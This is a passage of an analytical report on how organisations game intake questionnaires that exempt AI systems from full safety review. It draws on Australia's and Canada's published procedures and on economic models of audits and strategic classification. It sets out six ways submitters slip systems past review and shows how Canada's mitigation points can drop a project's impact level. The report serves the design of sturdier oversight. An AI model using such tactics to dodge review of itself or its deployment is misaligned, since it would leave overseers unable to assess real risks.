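# How intake questionnaires that exempt AI systems from full safety review are gamed

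## What an intake screen does and what counts as gaming it

An intake screen is a short questionnaire or rule that determines whether an AI system gets a full safety review. The team, company or agency responsible for the system (the submitter) answers questions about it. Depending on the answers, the system goes either to a full review, in which people other than the submitter examine it in detail, or down a light route with little or no review. The submitter usually knows the system best, and usually gains the most if the system takes the light route.

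Screens exist because submissions outnumber reviewers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, about 48 a week, and more than 450 reviews of uses that the company classes as sensitive. Careful review is also slow. When the Australian government trialled a review procedure in 2024, one assessment took more than 20 working days and involved more than 20 officials. That was an outlier among mostly simple cases, but legal advice alone usually took several weeks. A quick first step is meant to save that effort for the systems that need it. The government of New South Wales said that its new spreadsheet tool cuts an assessment from days to under 30 minutes, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*.

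AI systems meet such screens in four main settings:

- Frontier laboratories, which build the most capable models, compare test results with capability thresholds that they wrote in advance. Most of the company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* work this way.
- Product companies put a questionnaire in front of each launch. Microsoft's employees answer a few factual questions and software then assigns the requirements, while Meta's product teams receive what IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described as an "instant decision".
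- Government agencies screen their own projects, as in Australia, in Canada with its scored questionnaire, and in the United States, where federal agencies decide which of their uses are "high-impact".
- Some regulators let firms classify themselves, as the European Union does when it allows a provider to conclude that an exemption takes its system out of the high-risk category.

Organisations often start classifying their own AI systems before any regulator is involved. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a guide for organisations outside the Union, has each organisation assign its systems a preliminary risk category. One option is "uncertain", which leads to specialist review.

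### One screen from start to finish

Australia's federal government publishes its whole procedure, so outsiders can follow each step. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which wrote the form, has given federal agencies until 15 December 2026 to put mandatory assessments in place.

An agency first decides whether a proposed use of AI is in scope. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), a use is in scope if any one of five conditions holds:

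- its use, misuse or failure could do more than insignificant harm;
- it will materially influence administrative decisions;
- the public may deal with it directly, or feel significant effects from it, without human review;
- its design involves personal, sensitive or security classified data;
- the DTA has declared it an elevated risk.

For a use in scope, the agency names an assessing officer to fill in the form and an approving officer to sign it off. The assessing officer may come from the business area introducing the system. The person accountable for the system may hold one of the two posts.

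The assessing officer then completes the short part of the form, sections 1 to 4, which covers the problem, the system's purpose, alternatives that don't use AI, the people it may affect and the expected benefits. The core is a list of risks. For each one, the officer judges how likely the harm is and how serious it would be, and a matrix converts the two judgments into a rating of low, medium or high. This is a rating of inherent risk, which is the risk with the agency's standard safeguards in place but before it adds any new ones. The highest single rating becomes the overall rating, even if all the others are low. Officers who are unsure or disagree must choose the higher rating, and the DTA asks them to "try to be objective and honest".

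If every risk rates low, the assessing officer may recommend stopping there. The approving officer reviews the recommendation and its supporting analysis and, if satisfied, lets the project proceed. If any risk rates medium or high, the assessing officer must complete the full assessment, change the system's scope or function until every risk rates low, or abandon the project. The full assessment (sections 5 to 12) covers matters such as fairness, reliability, privacy and how people can contest a decision. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* attaches further duties to each result.

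| Result | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Out of scope | Document the scope check, obey existing law, and check again if the use changes materially |
| Low | Complete the short form, obtain the approving officer's endorsement, enter the use in an internal register, monitor it, and update the assessment after material changes |
| Medium | Do all that a low rating requires, complete the full assessment, and consider oversight by a board or senior executive |
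| High | Complete the full assessment, report to the agency's accountable official, and place the use under a board or senior executive; on deployment, also report to the DTA and review the use at least every 12 months |

Only the agency itself therefore checks a low rating, and neither of the two officers has to come from outside the project. The full assessment is longer and more demanding than the short form, but it isn't fully independent either, because it starts as the assessing officer's own account and consulting experts is advisable but optional. The agency must tell the DTA about the AI use only if the rating is high.

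### The two errors

A screen makes a mistake when it sends a high-risk system down the light route (a missed case) or a low-risk system to full review (a needless referral).

People notice needless referrals quickly, because the submitter loses weeks and complains, and the reviewers see that they have spent their time on something harmless. When the screen misses a case, the submitter is content, and nobody else looks at the system until it causes visible harm or someone goes back to check.

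Suppose a company screens 1,000 systems in a year, of which 50 are high-risk. The screen refers 200 to full review and catches 40 of the 50. The reviewers will learn that 160 of their 200 cases were needless, and managers may well conclude that the screen is too strict. The 10 missed cases are among the 800 systems on the light route. Unless the company checks some of those systems, its records will show the needless reviews but not the missed cases. A random check of 80 would find one missed case on average, and about a third of the time it would find none.

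Australia's trial of an AI assessment form could not show how often agencies wrongly rated risky uses as low, because it tested how workable the form was and did not examine the content of the answers. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* covers 43 assessments from 21 volunteer agencies in late 2024. Of these, 22 ended at the short form, 14 went further, and the agencies did not specify the type for the other 7. Only two uses were rated high. The DTA thought that agencies were mostly starting with simple projects, but it also said that officers unfamiliar with AI may have rated risky uses as low, so that those uses never reached the longer assessment. Some agencies put low-rated projects through the longer part as an exercise, which can expose missed cases, but the published results do not include the number of low ratings that turned out to be wrong.

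### Six forms of gaming

Gaming an intake screen means shaping the answers, the system's description or the system itself to avoid full safety review without lowering the risk. It takes six main forms, illustrated here with invented examples.

- False answers: the submitter states something untrue. A lender writes that its credit model uses no personal data, although customers' purchase histories feed it.
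- Slanted wording: each statement is defensible, but the choice of words misleads. A hospital describes software that ranks emergency patients as "a dashboard for staff".
- Cosmetic redesign: the submitter changes a feature that the form covers and leaves the danger as it was. A benefits office has a clerk approve automated refusals at a rate of one every few seconds, then reports that a human reviews every decision.
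- Splitting: the submitter divides one project into parts that each look harmless. An employer files separate forms for a CV reader, a scoring model and a program that sends rejections.
- Relabelling: the submitter puts the system in a category that attracts less scrutiny, such as pilot, research or assistive tool. A police force calls its face recognition system a pilot in the third year of daily use.
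- Never submitting: the system goes into service without a form. A sales team switches on a chatbot that came with software it already had.

All six leave the people who run the screen with a wrong picture of the system, or with no picture at all. How easy each one is depends on the form's design. Slanted wording is easiest when questions call for judgement. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, asked 38 university students to play scientists, product managers and user representatives and to complete one of three real assessment forms for an imaginary product. One student observed that answers to loosely defined questions could vary a good deal depending on who filled in the form and when. Another noticed that a team could satisfy many questions about safeguards by having an in-house procedure, whatever it contained. The students had no money or deadline at stake,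 so the study shows that such questions leave room for slanted answers, but not how far a real product team would use that room.

Factual questions leave less room for judgment. A third party can check whether a system processes health records, whereas the likelihood of harm is an estimate. Microsoft uses a small set of fact-based questions and has added quality control to the automatic routing. With factual questions, a submitter who wants the light route must either give a false answer or alter the system just enough to make the qualifying answer true.

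Relabelling depends on categories that exist for good reasons. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency exempts early-stage experiments, and Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment-LITE* provides a shorter form for low-risk trials and proofs of concept. Few people would want a full review before a short test on invented data. The label becomes a problem when a project keeps it after it has stopped being an experiment. To guard against this, the Australian exemption applies only if the work does not commit the agency running it to going ahead, fix later design decisions, risk harming anyone, or create or worsen privacy or security risks. An agency that is likely to proceed should apply the policy while it is still experimenting.

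Splitting and non-submission are harder to catch from the forms alone. A reviewer who reads three modest descriptions may have no reason to connect them, and a system that was never submitted doesn't appear in the forms at all. Australian agencies must document the scope check for every new use of AI, which leaves some trace, but the mandatory register covers only the uses they judged to be in scope. Anyone looking for missing systems has to check other sources, such as purchasing records or lists of installed software.

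### Error, avoidance, deceit and real risk reduction

A low rating can be wrong without anyone having gamed the screen. Honest error is common, because the risks of an unfamiliar technology are hard to rate. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, 43% of survey responses named the risk assessment as a challenging part of the form, and participants remarked that the officers filling it in "don't know what they don't know". An officer who has never heard that a summarising tool can invent facts will rate that risk low in good faith. Penalties don't help such an officer, who needs clearer questions and a colleague with the right expertise.

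In lawful avoidance, the submitter gives a true and complete account and takes a lighter route that the rules offer. For example, a team whose experiment meets all of Australia's conditions may skip the assessment. A company that trims a model to just below a published size cutoff and reports the size correctly has also broken no rule, even if the smaller model is almost as dangerous as the larger one. In that case the cutoff is at fault, and only the people who wrote the rule can fix it.

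A submitter commits deceit when it gives an account it knows to be false or leaves out a fact it knows would change the decision. The same test separates lawful avoidance from the more serious kinds of splitting, relabelling and cosmetic redesign. For example, an employer that files three separate forms for tools that work together deceives the reader if it omits the connection to escape review, but not if it states the connection in each form. The completed form seldom shows whether there was deceit. Comparing it with other records gives better evidence. Engineering documents may contradict an answer, or a second submission may describe an unchanged system in new words.

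Real redesign can look much like gaming on paper, because the submitter changes something and the rating falls, but the risk falls too. If the benefits office had stopped automating refusals and used the software only to speed up approvals, no claimant could have lost money to an automated refusal, and the lower rating would have been deserved. A good screen should encourage such changes. Australia's procedure does so openly by letting a team change a system's scope or function until it rates low. In the trial, 41% of survey responses reported that the assessment had led to changes in the project, though the survey did not establish how many of those changes made anyone safer.

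Letting teams amend a project to reach a low rating can reward cosmetic changes, so it matters which changes count. The trial version, in the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA) *3. Threshold assessment*, also let teams reach a low rating by amending their "risk controls", and officers rated each risk after taking planned safeguards into account. The DTA found that having to judge the risk and the safeguards together made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely. In the current version, officers rate the risk before considering any new safeguards, and risk controls are no longer on the list of permitted changes. To turn a medium rating into a low one, a team must therefore change what the system does or where it is used, rather than promise to monitor it closely.

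Knowing how a form is scored can help a team improve its system or game the form. One of Johnson and Heidari's students, puzzled by a form that turned answers into points, wanted to go back through a finished draft and see which other choices would have lowered the score. A team willing to rebuild its system could use a list of those choices to find useful improvements, but a team that wanted only the lighter review could use it to decide which answers to change.

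## What theory predicts about self-reported screening

Tax authorities, insurers and lenders depend on what people report about themselves, and economists have studied for decades when such reports are reliable. Intake screens raise the same problem, because reviewers can't check a submitter's answers without spending time or money. Most of the models below describe loans, taxes or used cars, so their numbers don't transfer to AI, but their logic applies wherever submitters respond to incentives.

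### When a false answer pays

Take a team whose honest answers would send its system to an eight-week review. If the team shades its answers and nobody notices, it saves eight weeks. If someone does notice, it goes through the review after all and suffers a penalty as well. Let V be the value of skipping the review, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. A team that cares only about the average outcome gains by misreporting when

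V > p × (V + F).

The sum in brackets is what the team loses if it is caught, which is the light route it hoped to keep plus the penalty. If V is eight weeks and p is 5%, the team gains by misreporting unless that loss is equivalent to at least 160 weeks of delay. The review itself accounts for eight of those weeks, so the penalty would have to be equivalent to at least 152 weeks, or almost three years.

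| Chance of detection | Total loss needed to deter (weeks) | Part of it that must be penalty (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 792 |
| 5% | 160 | 152 |
| 10% | 80 | 72 |
| 20% | 40 | 32 |
| 50% | 16 | 8 |
| 100% | 8 | 0 |

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives a more general version of the inequality. It models a decision-maker that scores people on features they can fake. To deter faking, the chance of detection times the total loss must be at least as large as the "rent", which is what a person saves by faking instead of taking the best honest alternative. Faking may itself take work, which reduces the rent. If a cosmetic redesign takes the team three weeks of engineering, the net saving is only five weeks, and at 5% detection a total loss of 100 weeks is enough to deter it. The rent also shrinks when the team could earn a low rating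 honestly through a real fix that takes little work.

In one worked example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or falsify a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. The loan is worth 1, and detection costs the applicant 2 in total. At 5% detection, lying has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant lies. At 40% detection, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. Better detection could likewise lead a team to redesign its system instead of relabelling it, if a redesign is affordable. If it isn't, the team goes to the full review that the questionnaire should have sent it to.

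A team that skips a review usually avoids more than the delay. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, argues that when duties rise with assessed risk, firms gain by reducing their formal exposure, and it describes this as a rational adaptation to competition and limited resources. Under Australia's procedure, for example, a high rating brings board oversight and reports to the Digital Transformation Agency as well as the longer form. A review can also end in an expensive redesign or a cancelled launch. Some teams have the opposite incentive, because a completed review protects them from blame if the system later does harm.

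Many teams also have more than one way to game a form. A team that can either misstate its data sources or call its product a pilot will stay honest only if both options are unattractive. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that this makes checks complementary, so checking data sources is more effective if someone also checks the pilot label. Finding the best way to allocate a fixed number of inspections becomes computationally intractable when there are many overlapping ways to cheat.

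### How the light route fills with the wrong systems

A team with a harmless system loses eight weeks if the screen refers it to full review. A team with a dangerous one may also lose its launch, so it has more to gain from the light route. Economists call the result adverse selection. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), the classic account, explains why bad used cars can drive out good ones. An owner knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon"), but a buyer doesn't, so both kinds sell at the same price. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale.

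In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value each unit of quality at 1, and buyers value it at 1.5. At a price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers will therefore pay at most 0.75p, which is less than the price, so no cars are sold even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

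An intake screen is more like Akerlof's insurance example than his used-car market. As premiums rise, he notes, the people who still buy insurance are increasingly those who expect to need it, because they can judge their own health better than the insurer can. Similarly, an exemption from review is worth most to the teams that expect the review to go badly. But the screen doesn't collapse as the used-car market can, because teams with harmless systems have no reason to leave the light route.

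Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are high-risk. If everyone answers honestly, the screen sends 90 of the 100 to full review, along with 90 harmless systems. Now suppose the teams behind 60 of those 90 high-risk systems understate the risk just enough to avoid full review.

| | All answers honest | 60 high-risk teams shade their answers |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in full review | 90 | 30 |
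| Low-risk systems in full review | 90 | 90 |
| Total in full review | 180 (18% of submissions) | 120 (12%) |
| Systems on the light route | 820 | 880 |
| Missed cases among them | 10 (1.2%) | 70 (8%) |

Missed cases rise sevenfold, but the referral rate drops from 18% to 12%, so a manager who looks only at that rate could conclude that teams are building safer systems. Reviewers see the high-risk share of their cases fall from half to a quarter, so they may ask for a looser screen, which would let even more high-risk systems through.

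Shading does the most damage when teams know which of their systems are dangerous, as the example assumes. Akerlof's result also depends on sellers knowing the quality of their cars. Trade resumes when buyers and sellers are equally ignorant about each car. If the 60 shaded forms came at random from the 180 systems due for review, about 30 would be high-risk. The light route would then hold 40 missed cases among 880 systems (4.5%), and the queue would still be 120.

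### Designing a rule that people will try to game

Strategic classification is the area of computer science that studies the contest between the author of a rule and the people the rule sorts. The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which begins with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books looks like a useful predictor. Once a school relies on that number, parents can raise it by filling an attic with books that nobody reads.

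The model is a game with two players. The rule-setter moves first and publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each case. The respondent sees the rule and may alter the case before submitting it. The rule-setter wants verdicts on the altered cases to match the truth about the original ones. A respondent whose true features are x submits the features y that maximise f(y) − c(x, y), where f is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c is the cost of getting from x to y. Acceptance adds 2 to the payoff, so the respondent alters a rejected case only if that costs less than 2. Under this model, a team filling in an intake questionnaire will change its description or its system if doing so costs less than avoiding full review is worth.

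Teams can therefore misstate their answers only so far before the effort outweighs the benefit, and a rule-setter who knows that limit can allow for it. For example, a form might score risk from 0 to 100 and give the light route to systems scoring 40 or less. If every team can easily take up to ten points off its score, but taking off an eleventh would be more trouble than the review, systems with true scores as high as 50 will get through. If the rule-setter lowers the cutoff to 30, only systems with true scores of 40 or less can reach it, and the screen sorts them correctly again.

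A stricter cutoff penalizes honest teams. A team whose system truly scores 35 now has to understate its score by five points to get the exemption it deserves, and if it reports 35, the system goes to review. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts the effort that deserving respondents spend on this as a harm in itself. A stricter cutoff can restore accuracy only if nearly everyone games the form to a similar degree.

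Screening questions are safer when they ask about things that are hard to change. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer whose message links to malware can't remove the link without defeating the message's purpose. A classifier that accounted for how hard each feature was to change outperformed a standard one, even when there was little gaming and the estimates of difficulty were rough. An AI screen could similarly ask whether the product needs patient records. A tool that ranks emergency patients can't work without them, whatever its makers call it. A question about human approval is easier to game because a developer can easily add a clerk who approves every output.

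Some manipulation rearranges activity without changing the total. In an example from *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), a consumer spreads spending over several credit cards, which lowers the recorded use of each card's limit but not the risk of default. A company does much the same when it splits one AI project over several intake forms.

Calculating the ideal questionnaire is unlikely to be practical. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some assumptions about how much effort manipulation takes, but proved that in general even a good approximation to the best rule is impractical to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the same definition of the game and also treats finding the best overall rule as intractable.

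In that model, respondents must spend money or effort to change their features, but typing "no" instead of "yes" takes neither. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) addresses this case. An agency scores people partly on facts it already holds and partly on what they report, and the people want either to gain a benefit or to avoid scrutiny. The paper proves that without audits, self-interested people will tell the truth only if the scoring ignores what they report. An organisation that never checks its forms is therefore relying on its staff's honesty, or on their fear of being exposed some other way.

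### Why some checks should be random

Checking every form would remove the incentive to lie, but it would also bring back much of the workload the screen was meant to avoid. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) began the economic study of this trade-off. In its model, one party observes an outcome, such as a firm's profit, and the other can learn it only through a costly audit. If each possible report must be either always or never audited, the best contract has lenders audit the firm only when it says it can't pay the agreed sum. The lenders therefore verify only the claims that would let the firm pay less. On an intake screen, the corresponding claims are the low-risk answers, since few teams have any reason to exaggerate their risk.

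Townsend then shows that random audits can do better than auditing every favourable claim. If auditors check every such claim, a liar is certain to lose, which is a stronger deterrent than necessary. They can lower the audit rate until lying is only just unattractive. In the eight-week example, if the penalty is worth 32 weeks and checks always expose a false answer, checking one form in five is enough. Checking the other four would not add to deterrence, although it might uncover honest mistakes.

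The choice of which forms to check has to be unpredictable, because a team that knows its form won't be checked faces no risk in lying. Estornell and colleagues prove that where a cutoff decides the outcome, the best policy is to audit every "suspicious" report with the same probability. A report is suspicious if the person could have gained by lying, given what the agency already knows. If auditors checked one kind of favourable claim less often than the others, liars would switch to it. Auditors don't need to check reports that other records already confirm, but they always check reports that those records rule out.

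They also give a condition for a related case, in which a fixed number of applicants, k, win a prize and the agency can audit B of them. Applicants can't expect to gain by lying if (1 + c) × B/k is at least 1, where c is the penalty as a multiple of the prize. If the agency audits 5% of the winners, c must be at least 19. With a prize of eight weeks, the minimum penalty is again 152 weeks.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a case where fines aren't available. The head of an organisation has one prize to award, such as a prestigious project, and several units want it. The head can check any unit's claim at a cost. The head does best by naming a favoured unit and a threshold. If no other unit's claim exceeds the threshold after subtracting the cost of checking it, the favoured unit wins without a check. Otherwise, the head checks the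 most valuable claim and awards the prize if it proves true. Checking every claim would be wasteful, because only the leading claim can change the result and a small gain in accuracy may not justify the cost. But when a claim exceeds the threshold, the head always checks the leading one because, as the table above shows, only certain detection deters a liar who has nothing to lose except the prize.

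*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) fits intake screens more closely than models with a single prize, because any number of teams can take the light route. In the paper, a regulator allocates quantities of a good, such as carbon permits, and can audit only a fixed number of firms. Firms that ask for little receive a basic allowance without an audit. Firms that ask for more face a random audit, which is more likely the larger the request. They get the full amount if they pass and less than they asked for if they aren't audited, so an honest firm prefers to be audited. An intake screen could copy this by capping the number of users on each light-route system until it passes a check.

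All these results assume that a check reveals the truth. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, find that self-reports are much harder to keep truthful when verification is noisy. When checks miss some false answers, the detection rate in the inequality is lower than the share of forms checked. If checks expose half of the false answers they cover, an organisation that needs 20% detection must check 40% of its favourable forms.

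### High stakes make answers less informative

An organisation that finds a questionnaire useful might rely on it more heavily. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains why this can backfire. People in its model differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how good they are at gaming the assessment. As the stakes rise, their behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about what they would naturally do.

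A second paper, Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, puts this into a simple equation. Applied to a screen, it reads

x = η + mβγ,

where x is how safe the system looks on the form and η is how safe it really is. The team's gaming ability is γ, m measures how easy the answers are to manipulate, and β is how strongly the decision depends on them. Suppose that m is 1 and that real safety and gaming ability are unrelated but vary equally across teams. With β at 0.5, real differences in safety account for 80% of the variation in the answers. With β at 1 they account for half, and with β at 2 for only 20%.

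In their slides on *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik include the private gain from a better result and the willingness to cheat in gaming ability, along with skill. If two teams have equally risky systems, the less scrupulous team is therefore more likely to get the light route.

The second paper recommends committing in advance to give the answers less weight than the data seem to justify. In its illustration, a naive decision-maker starts with a weight, β, of 1. As people adapt and the decision-maker readjusts, the weight might settle at 0.7, where it matches the statistical link between answers and truth. The best weight is lower, perhaps 0.6, because weaker incentives to game the answers produce more honest data. But at 0.6 the data would support a weight of about 0.75, so the decision-maker will be tempted to raise it, and the gaming would return. On a yes-or-no screen, an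 organisation could lower the weight by using outside records or a random draw to send some systems to review whatever their answers.

Teams also have more at stake when several people use their answers. Frankel and Kartik show that letting more observers see a person's actions can leave the existing observers worse informed. If an organisation also uses its safety form to set legal budgets or launch dates, teams have more reasons to shade their answers, and the safety reviewers may learn less from the form.

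Even when developers game a questionnaire, their answers can still separate safe systems from dangerous ones if a favourable answer takes less effort for a safe system. A request for test results may work this way, since a safe system passes at the first attempt while a dangerous one needs repairs. A request for a written assurance does not, because it takes both teams the same effort.

### Secret or public criteria

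The argument for secrecy is that a team that doesn't know the cutoff can't aim just below it. Hardt and colleagues accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to work well. A field experiment in Kenya, covered in the section on experiments, measured how much disclosure reduces accuracy.

They nevertheless call secrecy "not a robust solution", because criteria leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. Inferring them is easier inside an organisation, where submitters see the questions, hear the outcomes and talk to each other. Secrecy also keeps honest teams from using the criteria to improve their systems.

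Hiding the scoring rule can even reduce accuracy. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) compares a hidden rule with a published one when both are designed to account for gaming. It defines the "price of opacity" as the prediction error under the hidden rule minus the error under the published one, and gives a condition under which this difference is positive, meaning the published rule is more accurate. In the scoring example above, the rule-setter has lowered the cutoff to 30 because it expects safe teams to lower their reported scores. If the cutoff is secret and teams still believe it is 40, a team with a true score of 38 reports it unchanged and goes to review needlessly.

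Hidden screening criteria favour teams that have seen more past decisions. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) summarises related work, which found that when people learn a hidden rule from the results of others like themselves, unequal access to those examples leads to unfair outcomes between groups. A division that has filed forty forms will have a much better idea of what triggers a review than a new team, which has to guess.

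An organisation can publish its criteria and still leave outcomes uncertain. Under a probabilistic rule of the kind studied in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, people know the odds but not the result in advance. Similarly, in the audit models, the auditor announces the policy and cases are picked at random. Townsend observed that government agencies already made the timing of bank audits somewhat random. The case for secrecy is stronger for which forms will be checked than for the criteria. Each selection is a new random draw, so past decisions don't reveal it, and hiding it doesn't stop anyone from improving a system.

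### Where the assumptions fail inside a firm

Penalties inside a firm are weak. A manager can withhold a bonus or postpone a launch, but hardly anyone would hold up a team for three years over a questionnaire. If the harshest realistic penalty is equivalent to a 12-week delay, the total loss is 20 weeks and detection has to reach 40%. The people who would impose the penalty may also want the product to launch. Employees also differ in how much they fear exposure, and a contractor about to leave may hardly care. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that with a single audit rate, the best policy often deters the people with the most to lose and tolerates some gaming by the rest, because catching everyone would cost too much.

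Most of these models describe a single encounter, but submitters and reviewers deal with each other repeatedly. Repeated dealings can supply the missing penalty. If a team caught misreporting must send its next 19 systems to full review, and all of them would otherwise have taken the light route, it loses 152 weeks. But the reviewers then have 19 extra cases, and a team that files one form a year would need 19 years to complete the penalty, so the later reviews will hardly deter it. A long record can also guide the checks. *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance* (Ravikumar and Zhang, 2011) describes an authority that leaves a taxpayer alone at first and starts random audits once the run of low-income reports has lasted long enough. Reviewers might similarly check a division whose systems have all rated low for years. However, repeated dealings also teach submitters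 what reviewers overlook, and reviewers may hesitate to accuse colleagues they will keep working with.

Many staff are honest even when lying would benefit them, so a firm should expect less gaming than the simple inequality predicts. But in the 1,000-submission example, the 30 high-risk teams that told the truth each spent eight weeks in review while 60 others went ahead without it, which may make the honest teams less willing to tell the truth next time.

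Auditors can also impose severe penalties on honest staff by mistake. The light route in that example contains 810 low-risk systems. If auditors check 5% of them and wrongly accuse one in twenty of the teams they check, about two innocent teams a year would face the 152-week penalty. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks with mild ones.

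Finally, many submitters don't know how risky their own system is, as the Australian trial suggested. *Randomness in Tax Enforcement* (Scotchmer and Slemrod, 1988) similarly treats the income an auditor would assess as partly random, because the tax code is vague and auditors differ in their judgement. This uncertainty weakens adverse selection, since a team can't steer its most dangerous systems to the light route without knowing which they are. It also weakens deterrence, since penalties can't prevent honest mistakes. If the firm punishes only knowingly false answers, it may even discourage teams from learning the risk, because a team with doubts about its system is safer from punishment if it fills in the form before running the test that would settle them.

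## What the published forms and rules themselves reveal

In the simplest model, people have an incentive to answer falsely when the review they would avoid is more burdensome than the risk of being caught. Published forms list the points for each answer and the duties that follow from the result, so an outsider can estimate how much a favourable answer is worth. The forms alone are not evidence of how people behave, because users may be honest even when a form rewards understatement and may misreport even when it has no obvious weakness. The Canadian government publishes its form, including the points for each answer, and the European Union's rule for self-exemption is part of its AI Act.

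### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The requirement covers systems that make administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit, and systems that only assist the official who decides. The scoring rules are in the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a central agency, maintains the form and oversees compliance.

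The form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the safeguards that the department has in place.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
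| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The tool adds up the risk answers into a raw score and expresses it as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high). Almost a third of the risk points come from questions about data, many of which are factual, such as whether the system uses personal information. Nearly another third come from questions about impact, where officials must judge how badly a decision could affect someone's rights, health or income.

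The mitigation score has no effect on the level until it reaches 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points. The tool then deducts 15% from the raw score.

Suppose a department's project has a raw score of 99. That is 58.6% of the maximum, so the project is at Level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points, nothing changes. With 62, the score falls by 14.85 points to 84.15, or 49.8%, and the project drops to Level II. The last mitigation point is therefore worth almost 15 risk points, and the 61 before it are worth nothing on their own. (The calculation takes "15%" to mean 15% of the raw score, the natural reading of the Secretariat's wording. If it meant 15 percentage points, the project would fall to 43.6%, also Level II.)

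The same thing happens near each cutoff:

| Level without the deduction | Level with it | Raw scores affected |
|---|---|---|
| II | I | 44 to 49 |
| III | II | 86 to 99 |
| IV | III | 128 to 149 |

A department in one of these ranges with 58 mitigation points has a strong reason to look for four more. It may find them by adding an audit trail or a better appeals process, as the Secretariat presumably hopes, or by reading its existing procedures generously. It doesn't need to have consulted anyone, because the other safeguards are worth up to 67 points. The Secretariat tells departments to be ready to produce documents that support their answers, which should discourage pure invention, but a document can prove that a procedure exists even if the procedure doesn't work. Australia no longer counts new safeguards in its initial rating, whereas Canada scores them separately but still lets them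 lower the final level.

### What a lower level saves

The level determines the department's duties under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive was revised on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The table below compares Levels II and III in the earlier text and in the draft revision, the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

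| Duty | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement (both texts) | The system may decide without direct human involvement | A human must make the final decision |
| Approval to operate | Earlier text: none. Draft: the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | Both texts: the deputy head, who runs the department |
| Staff training | Earlier text: documentation only. Draft: general training on using and explaining the system | Earlier text: completed courses. Draft: recurring training that includes technical aspects |
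| Peer review (both texts) | At least one expert | At least one expert |

For a department that wants to automate decisions fully, the requirement that a human make the final decision probably matters most, because it can remove much of the saving that motivated the project. In the example, 62 mitigation points would allow a department to fully automate a system whose raw score had put it in the high-impact band.

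The difference between Levels I and II matters more for outside scrutiny, because Level I projects need no peer review. From Level II upwards, the department has to consult at least one qualified expert and publish the review or a summary. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) asks reviewers to first compare the department's answers with the available evidence and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. A reviewer should therefore still check the answers of a department that has skewed them to drop from Level III to Level II, but a department that drops to Level I avoids this check.

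The check also has limits at the higher levels, because the department selects the reviewer and may pay the fee. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest, which the reviewer must disclose and the department must assess and mitigate. The guide also recommends reviewers from outside the department and warns against pairs of departments reviewing each other's work. It suggests allowing one to three months for the review, so a project that qualifies for Level I also saves that time.

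The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage a workload of claim recalculations show these consequences. They give a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and Level I, and list "None" for peer review. A single low score doesn't suggest gaming, since many government tools really are low-risk. An unusual number of scores just under a cutoff (bunching) would be better evidence.

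### Unknown answers and repeated attempts

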